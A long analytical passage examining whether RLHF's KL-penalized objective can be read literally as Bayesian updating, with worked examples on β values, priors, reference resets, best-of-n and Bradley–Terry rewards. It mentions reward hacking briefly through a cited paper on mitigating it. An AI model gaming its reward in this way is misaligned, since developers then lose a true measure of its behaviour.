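The arrangement that aims at π* performed best, but this result fits both readings, because someone who regards the penalty as a regularizer also expects a correct gradient to work better than an accidental one. The stable runs with K3 in the loss are more informative because they improved the models without π* as their target. At least some successful training with a "KL penalty" therefore doesn't approximate the posterior that the Bayesian reading describes. Liu and colleagues attribute the confusion to developers who choose an estimator for how well it measures the divergence and overlook the term's role as a loss.

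### How developers choose β

In the Bayesian table, β sets how much one point of reward counts as evidence. At the optimum, if a response scores one point more than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by exp(1/β). For the values of β that developers use, some of these factors are very large.

| β | Where it appears | exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | highest value in the tests by Shah and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues | 2.7 |
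| 0.05 | lowest value in the synchronous tests by Shah and colleagues | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.02 | InstructGPT | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.005 | asynchronous tests by Shah and colleagues | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |
| 0.001 | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, according to Huang and colleagues | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |

Given the problems with estimators, not every row describes a run that was moving toward π*, but the sizes are still informative. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a one-point lead means that people pick the better response 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1. With InstructGPT's coefficient, that mild preference becomes a factor of 5 × 10²¹ in π*. Nobody believes that a human preference is evidence that strong. A practical run almost certainly ends long before it reaches such odds, in which case the number of training steps affects the final policy at least as much as β does.

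Tiny coefficients make better sense when the reward is a check against a known answer. Passing a reliable check is close to conclusive evidence that an answer is correct, so a Bayesian should want a small β, which takes the optimum close to the filtered model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and a correct answer earns one point. The optimum solves it only 40% of the time at β = 1, but more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β gave better results in the stable arrangements. The Bayesian reading supports a sound choice of β here, but plain reward maximization supports the same choice.

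Many recipes for training reasoning models now drop the KL penalty. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this common practice and cites three successors to GRPO: DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO. The stated reason is that the penalty may limit reasoning by keeping the model too close to its reference. In Lu and colleagues' comparisons on three small models, DAPO beat GRPO by an average of 1.5, 1.6 and 5.2 percentage points across mathematics benchmarks. But DAPO also changes the limits on step size and the choice of training problems, so these gains can't all be attributed to dropping the penalty.

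These recipes still have the problem that worried Korbak and colleagues. Lu and colleagues report that variety falls sharply as training goes on, and they list a growing number of methods for preventing this. Their own method delays the collapse by varying the instructions that accompany each problem. They describe this as regularization, because averaging over many instructions keeps the model from overfitting to one of them. So developers who remove the KL penalty often still need a restraint, but it doesn't have to refer to π0. This is roughly what critics of the Bayesian reading expected.

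Developers who keep the penalty choose β by trial and error. DeepSeek's report on its DeepSeek-V3.2 model (2025) says that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work best. A Bayesian might explain this by saying that rewards are more reliable in some subjects than in others, and that more reliable evidence should count for more. If so, one should be able to measure how often the reward is right in each subject and calculate β from that. Picking the β that gives the best benchmark score doesn't test this explanation.

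Another common practice, used in GRPO, is to divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation across a group of attempts. The weight of the evidence then depends on how often the model already succeeds, whereas a likelihood does not. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.3 when it succeeds one time in ten. With the same β, a correct answer therefore counts for two-thirds more against the penalty on the harder problem, and its weight changes as the model improves.

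The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold the KL divergence near a target raises β when the model has moved too far and lowers it when the model has moved too little. Suppose every reward doubles, so that A, B and C score 0, 2 and 4. If the rewards are log-likelihoods, the evidence is now twice as strong, and the posterior should move much further from the prior. The controller would instead double β and bring the model back to the same probabilities as before. This is the right behavior if β is meant to limit how far the model can move, but on the Bayesian interpretation it discards the information about how strong the evidence was.

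A tuned coefficient may still be compatible with Bayesian inference. Statisticians who distrust their own model sometimes raise its likelihood to a power below one, chosen from data, which makes the posterior less concentrated. But they begin with a likelihood for something they observed and can say what the power corrects for. In RLHF, practitioners usually tune β before identifying any observation whose likelihood the reward could represent, and there may be no such observation.

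## Whether the base model is a prior belief

The Bayesian reading needs a prior as well as an observation. A prior is someone's degree of belief in each of a set of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. A detective might give the butler 60%, the gardener 30% and the cook 10%, which makes sense because one of them did it. In RLHF the hypotheses are responses. When a user asks for a poem about rain, no poem is the true one, so it is hard to say what a 1% degree of belief in a particular poem would mean. A base model's probability is closer to a frequency, namely how often a given text follows prompts like this one. Bayes' rule is a rule for revising someone's beliefs, and it isn't obvious whose beliefs these frequencies would be.

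### Whose belief it could be

Although developers choose π0, it is hard to treat it as their belief, because they know that base models repeat popular errors, which is one reason for training them further. They also adjust π0 without learning anything new, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they lowered its sampling temperature. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results. The reference model's probabilities for A, B and C change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which lowers C's probability in the optimum at β = 1 from 34% to 11%. If π0 were the developers' credence, they would have become more confident in A for no reason.

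Treating π0 as the human raters' prior belief is no better, because their opinions already enter through the reward and this would count those opinions twice.

The people who wrote the training text have beliefs, but the corpus mixes them together. If sixty writers are certain that the Nile is the longest river and forty are equally certain that it is the Amazon, a model trained on their text will assign 60% probability to the Nile and 40% to the Amazon, though none of the writers is in doubt. Writers also joke, write fiction and repeat claims they don't believe.

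The most serious candidate is the model itself, viewed as a predictor of text, as Hubinger and colleagues view it. Exactly one text comes next in any given document, so "the next text is y" is a hypothesis that can be true, even when y is a poem. In the ideal case Fan describes, each document comes from some unknown task, and the predictor with the lowest average loss starts with a prior over tasks, updates it on the examples in the prompt, and averages the predictions of the tasks that remain plausible. A network with unlimited capacity and data could come arbitrarily close to this predictor. There is therefore good reason to regard π0(y) as a credence, but it is a credence about what someone will write.

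Real networks may fall short of this ideal by being too confident away from their training data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted neural networks to demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand, then used them as reference models. They trained the networks by maximum likelihood, as in pretraining, so each network's variance reflected how much the experts' actions varied. But away from the demonstrations, where a sensible prior would be widest, the variance collapsed to nearly zero. With Gaussian policies, the KL penalty includes the squared difference between the two policies' means divided by twice the reference's variance, so a standard deviation ten times smaller makes this term a hundred times larger for the same difference. Training became slow and unstable because the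 penalty was strongest where the reference had no data to support it. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows away from the data, solved the problem.

Language models output discrete tokens and learn from far more data, so they may not collapse in the same way. But maximum likelihood directly fits only the variety in the data, and a prior should also represent uncertainty about cases the data don't cover.

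### A common wrong answer

Suppose that 60% of the relevant texts wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, 40% name Canberra, and a base model has learned these shares exactly. Its probabilities perfectly forecast what people write, but they are poor credences about which answer is right, since anyone with an atlas should be nearly certain that it is Canberra.

A language model's probabilities for different responses can't sum to more than one, but credences that those responses are correct can. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different responses, so the model divides probability between them. Both can be right, though, so someone who is 95% sure the answer is Canberra should be 95% sure that each response is right.

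Now suppose that raters approve or reject each answer, and that many of them share the misconception. They approve "Sydney" 80% of the time and "Canberra" 50% of the time. Out of 100 texts, they approve 48 that answer "Sydney" and 20 that answer "Canberra", so Sydney's share rises from 60% of all texts to 71% of approved texts. This correctly applies Bayes' rule to texts.

The calculation about texts compares how often raters approve two different answers in the actual world. Someone who wants to know whether Sydney is the capital needs to compare how often raters would approve "Sydney" if it were the capital with how often they would if it weren't. If those rates are 90% and 80%, an approval multiplies the odds that Sydney is the capital by only 1.125, so a reader who started at 10% should end at about 11%.

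Better raters improve the model without removing this difference. If they approve "Canberra" 95% of the time and "Sydney" 5% of the time, conditioning on approval raises the probability that the model answers "Canberra" from 40% to 93%. That improvement comes from what the raters know, so it doesn't show that 40% was a reasonable degree of belief that Canberra is Australia's capital.

### A population instead of a believer

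The best reply on behalf of the Bayesian reading is that conditional probability requires only a joint distribution, in this case over texts and approvals, and not anyone's beliefs. If a rater reviews responses sampled from the reference model and discards the ones they reject, the distribution of the remaining responses is the filtered model. This is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on approval. Doctors use Bayes' rule in a similar way when they combine a test result with the prevalence of a disease, which is a fact about patients rather than a belief.

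Someone who knows only how a case arose can also use a frequency as a credence. Suppose we pick one of the misinformed raters' approved answers at random and seal it in an envelope. A person who knows the share of each answer should be 71% sure that the sealed one is Sydney. That is a sound Bayesian belief about the envelope's contents, but it has little bearing on which city is the capital of Australia.

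If we interpret the reference model as a population of texts, any model can serve as the reference, because every model defines such a population. Lowering the temperature switches to a less varied population without implying that anyone has become more confident. Fine-tuning on labelers' answers changes the population from roughly the text on the web to the kind of answers those labelers write.

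Bayes' rule has less authority under the population reading than it has over beliefs. Someone who learns that an event has occurred has to condition on it to keep their beliefs consistent. A developer who would rather have only the best member of the filtered population has a different goal, as the critics of Korbak and colleagues had argued, and isn't being inconsistent.

The population reading also limits what a developer can condition on. Hubinger and colleagues stress that we can condition a predictor only on observations that could appear in its data, not on facts about the world. In an example they borrow, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. We can ask the predictor for futures in which the camera shows the diamond, but in some of those a thief has taken it and put up a screen showing its picture. A rater's approval is also an observation, so conditioning on it selects text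 that a rater would approve, which is true only to the extent that raters approve what is true.

A predictor's inferences from a condition also depend on what it has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, while one that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake.

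### Do language models predict coherently?

If the model is supposed to hold the belief, its probabilities should at least be consistent with one another. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one such requirement, called the martingale property. Suppose a model sees 50 tosses of a biased coin and predicts the next one, then makes up 25 more tosses and predicts again. Averaged over many continuations, its prediction should stay the same, because the tosses it invented contain no new information about the coin. Any Bayesian predictor must have this property when the order of the data doesn't matter.

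Falck and colleagues compared six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, with a Bayesian reference model. After 50 observed coin tosses, most models stayed within the reference's 95% interval over continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over continuations of 100 tosses, they fell outside it more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning from examples in the prompt isn't Bayesian.

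Long continuations are a severe test of any approximation. If a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations. They also found that the largest GPT-3 model did better on the coin tosses than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggested that instruction tuning may explain the difference. That would be a problem for the Bayesian reading, because the usual reference model has also been instruction-tuned.

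In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models violate the exact requirements, but measure how much worse their predictions are than an ideal Bayesian's. They report the extra loss in bits per prediction, where one bit is the amount needed to record a fair coin toss. Before scoring, they mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions to avoid probabilities near zero. After 256 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction on two-way outcomes and 0.039 on four-way outcomes, and the 14B model's was about half as much. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially when there were few examples.

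These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues, because a model can predict the next real observation almost perfectly and still drift when it continues from observations it generated itself. The drift is a concern for RLHF, which also involves long stretches of text written by the model. However, the martingale test doesn't apply directly to this text, because the order of words in a response matters.

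Other tests separate the prior from the update. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often started with biased expectations about a coin but then updated in a broadly Bayesian way, so most of the error came from the prior. This supports the claim that models can do Bayesian inference, but not a theory that relies on the model's starting probabilities as the prior.

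*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tested models that had only been through pretraining. In one example, a speaker's favorite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is a statement that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The test measures how much this statement shifts the model's odds between the two writers and compares that with the shift implied by the model's own likelihoods. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between actual and implied shifts ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 for the models listed in detail, and it generally rose with model size. All the models updated too little. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by about 3. Imran and colleagues caution that token probabilities may not be a good measure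 of the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

The way a researcher prompts a model can change its answers considerably. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled, which is necessary for coherence but not sufficient. On a common-sense test, the answers from these sequences were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once, as it normally would. Showing it five of its normal answers first restored accuracy to 78%. Anyone who calls the model's probabilities its prior therefore has to say which way of prompting reveals them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of Bayesian methods for coordinating AI agents, likewise warns that coherence tests can be sensitive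 to prompting, and that the right Bayesian target for pretrained models is often unclear.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report the most favorable results in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to its opposite would pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns $1. When the questions came in separate conversations, the models were open to Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within a single conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

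Filbry and colleagues also gave open models a fictional classification problem, along with the prior and all the other probabilities needed to solve it. Models that answered without reasoning first ended up assigning the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian would. When they reasoned first, newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian's performance.

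A model that reasons can carry out Bayesian inference, but the probabilities in this test are numbers the model writes down after a calculation. The prior in the formula for π* is instead the probability that the model writes a given response. A model could write "Canberra, and I'm 95% sure" in only 40% of its responses, and RLHF would use 40% as the prior for that response.

### Replacing the prior during training

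Developers usually measure the KL penalty from a fine-tuned model rather than the base model, and some replace that reference model during training. This would be a practical problem for treating the base model as the prior even if the base model were perfectly coherent. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training on checkable answers tends to stall after a few hundred steps, because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective. The ProRL recipe therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same technique and keeps the penalty between resets, because the penalty preserves variety and stabilizes training.

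Resetting looks like the Bayesian practice of using the posterior from one update as the prior for the next, which Korbak offered as an account of successive stages of training. That practice is sound when each update uses new evidence. Here every round uses the same reward, so its effect accumulates over rounds as it does over the update steps behind early stopping. If every round reaches its optimum, n rounds give the same result as one optimal round with coefficient β/n. For A, B and C, with β = 1 in every round, the probabilities change as follows.

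| Rounds completed | A | B | C | Single round with the same optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | β = 1 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | β = 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | β = 1/3 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | β = 1/5 |

By the end of round five, the model's KL divergence from the original reference is 2.18. The divergence used in the penalty is only 0.015, because it is measured from the model at the end of round four. Developers can also update the reference gradually. If its log-probabilities move a tenth of the way towards the trained model's after each round, ten rounds shift the reference as far as one full reset.

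Conditioning on the same event twice has the same effect as conditioning on it once. If a yes-or-no check has already filtered a model's responses, applying it again changes nothing, since every remaining response has passed. Repeated rounds with an exponentiated reward instead treat each pass as a fresh, independent observation, so the Bayesian reading can justify them only if new evidence, such as new human judgments, arrives between rounds. The regularization reading doesn't need new evidence to justify replacing the base model with the newly trained one after each round, because the penalty only has to limit how far the model moves in that round.

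Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same equality between k rounds and one round at β/k. In their experiments, however, resets led to a higher true reward than lowering β. They attribute this to resets steering training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the network's parameters barely change the reward and where the reward model was more accurate. In theory both procedures have the same optimum, so the benefit must come from the path that training takes and from stopping short of that optimum. A prior and a likelihood determine only the optimum, so they can't explain the difference.

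## Which observation would have the reward as its log-likelihood

If we accept the reference model as a prior over a population of responses, we still need an observation and its probability given each response to apply Bayes' rule. The Bayesian reading is literal only if exp(r/β) is proportional to that probability. The optimality variable can't serve as the observation, because its probability is defined from whatever reward the developer has chosen. We learn more by starting from events that a rater or a program could record, working out their probabilities, and seeing which reward and β each event requires.

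### What a Bradley–Terry score leaves open

Comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this constant, C(x), can vary arbitrarily with the prompt x.

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change π*, so ordinary RLHF can ignore the constant. But a likelihood also determines how often the observation occurs. With scores of −2, −1 and 0, it occurs for 29% of the reference model's responses, as before. With scores of −7, −6 and −5, it would occur for only 0.2%. The posterior is the same in both cases, and no comparison between responses could show which rate is right.

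The posterior doesn't determine the likelihoods either. According to *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, the ratio of posterior to prior in a literal Bayesian update must average one under the prior. The ratios in the example, 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43, meet this condition. To turn them into likelihoods, we have to multiply them by the overall probability of the observation, which could be anything up to 0.29, because above that the likelihood for C would exceed one.

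Real rewards often exceed this upper limit. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the labelers' example answers averaged zero, which puts exp(r) above one for some of them. Subtracting the maximum reward works only if developers know that maximum. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) subtracts it for a robot's immediate rewards, but notes that the maximum for long-run value is generally unknown. Nobody knows the highest score a reward model would give to any text, either. The other remedy, like Levine's deletion of the optimality variable, means no longer treating exp(r) as a probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting weight an "undirected potential" and describes control-as-inference as "computation, not statistical inference".

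Even the boundary between prior and likelihood is not fixed. Levine notes that we can move a non-uniform prior into the reward without changing the result. In the example, a uniform prior with rewards of −0.51, −0.20 and −0.30 has the same optimum as π0 with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

The observation could also be that an action is optimal in the literal sense. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) counts an action as optimal if the best policy, which the learner doesn't yet know, would take it. This is a real event, and someone uncertain about the environment can assign it a probability. However, exp(r) isn't that probability, and the paper argues that treating it as such produces invalid and sometimes very poor posteriors. Using the correct probability wouldn't make the Bayesian reading of RLHF work either. If we know that responses A, B and C score 0, 1 and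 2, the probability of being the best is 0 for A and B and 1 for C. Conditioning on optimality then makes the model always answer C, which is the collapse that the KL penalty is supposed to prevent.

### Beating a fixed answer

Wang and colleagues start with a yes-or-no variable G that people could observe, where G = 1 means that a response is good. They take the goal of training to be the reference model conditioned on G = 1. As in Korbak and colleagues' example of inoffensive texts, the reward that produces this target at β = 1 is the log-probability of G = 1 given y.

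If raters had simply approved or rejected each response, a reward model fitted to their verdicts would estimate the log-odds of approval, and the right reward would be log σ(r). With comparisons, the free constant makes this transformation meaningless. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a particular reference answer, y_ref. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that event as σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)), so the reward to train on is

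u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)).

The constant C(x) is present in both scores and cancels, and σ never exceeds one, so both problems with the raw score disappear.

Let B be the reference answer. A beats B with probability 0.27, and C beats B with probability 0.73. Another copy of B wins half the time, since the rater can only guess. Multiplying these probabilities by π0 and rescaling gives 0.42 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.19 for C. Keeping only the sampled responses that win, about 38% of them, would produce this distribution without any training. One win is fairly weak evidence. It raises the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.19, while the raw reward at β = 1 raises it to 0.34.

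Four independent wins against B are much stronger evidence. The likelihoods are then the fourth powers of the winning probabilities, and the posterior is 0.06, 0.37 and 0.57. Training on u with β = 1/4 has this posterior as its optimum, so here 1/β is the number of wins.

The raw score differs from this log-likelihood because exp(r(y) − r(y_ref)) is the odds that y wins (its probability of winning divided by its probability of losing), while Bayes' rule requires the probability itself. The two are nearly equal when y almost always loses but far apart when it almost always wins. Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers that raters prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so training on the raw reward with β = 1 multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is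 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two answers, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model could reliably tell them apart.

Specifying the event also determines how to combine several rewards, because log-likelihoods of independent observations add. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, while another wins 45% and 99% of the time, respectively. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so training on the sum leaves their relative probability unchanged. But the first response wins both comparisons 81% of the time and the second only 45%, so Bayes' rule favors the first by a factor of 1.8. Wang and colleagues derive this way of combining rewards by assuming that, for a given response, judgments of the two properties are independent.

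### A reference answer that almost nothing beats

The choice of reference answer is part of the observation, so it affects the posterior. The table shows the result of one win against reference answers with different scores.

| Score of the reference answer | Share of π0's responses that win | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as A) | 61% | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 1 (same as B) | 38% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
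| 2 (same as C) | 20% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The last row matches the ordinary RLHF optimum at β = 1 to two decimal places. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but it follows from their formula. If R is the score of the reference answer, then

σ(r − R) = exp(r − R) / (1 + exp(r − R)).

As R grows, the denominator approaches 1 for every response, and the likelihood becomes approximately exp(r(y)) exp(−R). The constant exp(−R) cancels when we normalize, so the posterior approaches π0(y) exp(r(y)) / Z.

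The raw reward is, up to a constant, the log-likelihood of a response winning against an answer that almost nothing beats. A smaller β corresponds to more such wins. InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to fifty of them, all independent and by the same response.

This interpretation also relies on the Bradley–Terry model for very uneven comparisons, where the model is easy to doubt. Suppose that raters click the wrong button 1% of the time and that the reference answer scores 10. Almost every win against the reference is then a misclick, whichever response wins, so the posterior stays at the prior of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Without misclicks, it would be 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

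### Choosing from a pool

A less peculiar observation leads to the same limit. Suppose a rater sees n responses from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r). Ziegler and colleagues assumed this kind of choice when they showed people four responses at a time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies the same procedure as a way to sample from a language model, where a computer picks the response with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). It proves that the distribution of the chosen response approaches the tilted distribution with β = λ as n grows. The paper doesn't present this choice as a rater's judgment, but the same calculation applies to a person who chooses this way.

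In a large pool of n responses, the total weight is about nZ and hardly depends on the response y, so the rater chooses y with probability close to exp(r(y))/(nZ). A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model on the reward model's own scale has λ = 1, so this observation fixes β at 1.

When n = 2, the choice is an ordinary comparison between two samples, and the preferred responses follow the distribution 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. Labelers make this observation in practice, and fine-tuning a model to imitate the responses they prefer moves it towards the corresponding posterior. Wang and colleagues included a similar step before reinforcement learning, although another model had written the responses. In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, developers instead fit r to the comparisons and then train towards a distribution that would require choosing from a far larger pool.

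For small λ, the pool may have to be enormous. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees that the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 0.1 with a pool of 5 responses at λ = 1, about 55,000 at λ = 0.1 and about 10²² at λ = 0.02. This is a worst-case guarantee, so smaller pools may be enough in practice. But if λ is close to zero, the pool must at least be large enough to include the best response, which can be very rare under π0.

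### The best of n

If the judge always picks the response with the highest reward, the procedure becomes best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a model's answers without further training. Take one response y from the reference model and compare it with n − 1 fresh ones. Let F(y) be the reward quantile of y, which is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. If there are no ties, y beats all the others with probability F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Each of the n responses is equally likely to be the best, so the overall probability of the event is 1/n, and Bayes' rule gives

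πₙ(y) = n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ π0(y).

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the same formula for the output of best-of-n sampling. Choosing the best of n therefore amounts to conditioning a response on beating n − 1 fresh samples, and the log-likelihood is (n − 1) log F(y). In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show that best-of-n sampling gives the optimum of the RLHF objective when the reward is log F(y) and the KL coefficient is 1/(n − 1).

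Their exact formula adds a correction for ties, which matters in the example because there are only three possible responses. In a sample of four, A is the best only if all four are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13. The best is A or B with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so it is B with probability 0.53 and C with probability 0.34.

Unlike exp(r), a quantile is a probability, and it doesn't change if we add a constant to every reward or transform the rewards in any other way that preserves the order of the responses. If C scored 200, the best-of-four result would be the same, but the RLHF optimum would put almost all its probability on C. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes that best-of-n sampling doesn't give the optimum of the usual objective with the raw reward.

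The log quantile also rises much more steeply among bad responses than among good ones. With n = 16, moving from the 50th to the 99th percentile multiplies a response's likelihood by about 28,000, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th multiplies it by only 1.15. Sessa and colleagues conclude that this reward does more to discourage bad responses than to encourage exceptional ones.

They also apply the method in rounds, using the improved model to generate candidates for the next round. In the ideal case, two rounds of best-of-four are equivalent to one round of best-of-sixteen. The final winner has beaten three responses in its own group and then three other group winners, each of which had beaten three more. This gives 3 + 3 × 4 = 15 opponents, which matches the formula. Replacing the reference model between rounds has a literal Bayesian justification in this case, because each round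 adds new opponents instead of counting the same reward again.

### When the raw score is a log-likelihood ratio

When preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources, with distributions p₊ and p₋, the fitted Bradley–Terry score is a log-likelihood ratio without any transformation. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the score equals log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), up to a constant for each prompt.

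This is an ordinary likelihood ratio, but the response is the observation and its source is the hypothesis. In the Bayesian reading of RLHF, the response has to be the hypothesis. The score can also serve as the log-likelihood in that reading if the rejected responses come from π0. Multiplying π0 by p₊/π0 then gives p₊, so RLHF with β = 1 would reproduce the distribution of preferred responses.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study a case where p₊ has a clear meaning. The preferred response is the best of n samples from a model π0, and the rejected response is a separate sample from the same model. The fitted score is then log(πₙ(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant, where πₙ is the best-of-n distribution. The paper doesn't apply this result to RLHF, but if π0 is also the reference model and the fitted score is the reward, the optimum at β =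 1 is exactly πₙ. The reward is then, up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the observation that a response is the best of n, with no coefficient left to tune.

The size of the rewards then depends on how the developers collected the data. In the example, the scores are −0.51, 0.41 and 0.64 for n = 2 and −1.53, 0.56 and 1.24 for n = 4. The judge's ranking is the same, but the gap between A and C increases from 1.15 to 2.77. Developers who don't know how a dataset was made can't tell how much evidence one point of reward represents.

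In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same pool of n responses as the preferred one, and is either a random member or the worst. Pukdee and colleagues show that an exact Bradley–Terry model generally doesn't exist for such pairs. Their idealized judge always picks the better response, so widening the gap between the two scores always improves the fit. If the scores are bounded, the fitted gaps approach those for independently drawn responses as n grows. The upper bound on the error is proportional to 1/(n − 1) when the rejected response is random and falls exponentially with n when it is the worst. Ordinary comparisons have n = 2, where these bounds are weakest.

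### Passing a check

When the reward comes from a yes-or-no check, the observation is simply that the response passes, and the posterior is the filtered model.

However, developers usually train on a reward of 1 or 0. A failing response has a likelihood of 0, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity. When failing responses get a reward of 0 instead, the tilted distribution still gives them some probability. Dymetman proves that the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as β tends to 0. Each response's probability converges, and the forward divergence, KL(filtered, tilted), tends to 0. But the reverse divergence, KL(tilted, filtered), is infinite for every positive β, because the filtered model gives failing responses no probability.

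Ordinary language models have the same problem because they give every text some probability. Training that minimizes the reverse divergence therefore can't target the exact posterior. It can only use a small β, which Dymetman argues tends to make real models collapse onto a few correct answers.

A positive β can have an exact meaning if the check is fallible. Suppose raters approve correct answers 95% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 19. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones produces the same update if exp(1/β) = 19, which gives β = 0.34. Anyone who can measure the raters' error rates can therefore calculate β.

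Dymetman proposes setting β by choosing a target share of valid responses, which is easier to interpret than the coefficient. But this method makes the strength of the evidence depend on how often the model already succeeds, as GRPO's rescaling of rewards does. To reach a share of 90%, a model that starts at 20% needs β = 0.28, while one that starts at 2% needs β = 0.16.

### What developers would have to fix

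*BoNBoN* describes best-of-n sampling and RLHF as members of one large family, in which a non-decreasing function of the reward reweights the reference model. Any such function with an upper bound can be rescaled into the probability of some event, so it is easy to invent an observation that fits. Requiring a real observation is much more restrictive, because that observation determines both the reward and β.

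| Observation about the response | Reward to train on | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wins one comparison with B | log σ(r − r(B)) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| It wins four independent comparisons with B | log σ(r − r(B)) | 1/4 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| It beats an almost unbeatable answer once | r | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| A Bradley–Terry rater picks it from a very large pool | r | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
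| It is the best of four samples | log F, corrected for ties | 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| It passes a check that only A fails | 1 or 0 | towards 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In standard RLHF, nobody makes any of these observations about the responses used for training. The reward model scores those responses, but nobody compares them with a reference answer or picks them from a pool. Developers usually keep the raw score and tune β separately.

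A defender of the Bayesian reading can fairly reply that the observation may be hypothetical. A reward model predicts what raters would say, so we can condition on a verdict they would probably give without actually collecting it, as Wang and colleagues do. But the developer still has to specify the verdict, and the raw score with β = 0.02 would be a strange way to specify one.

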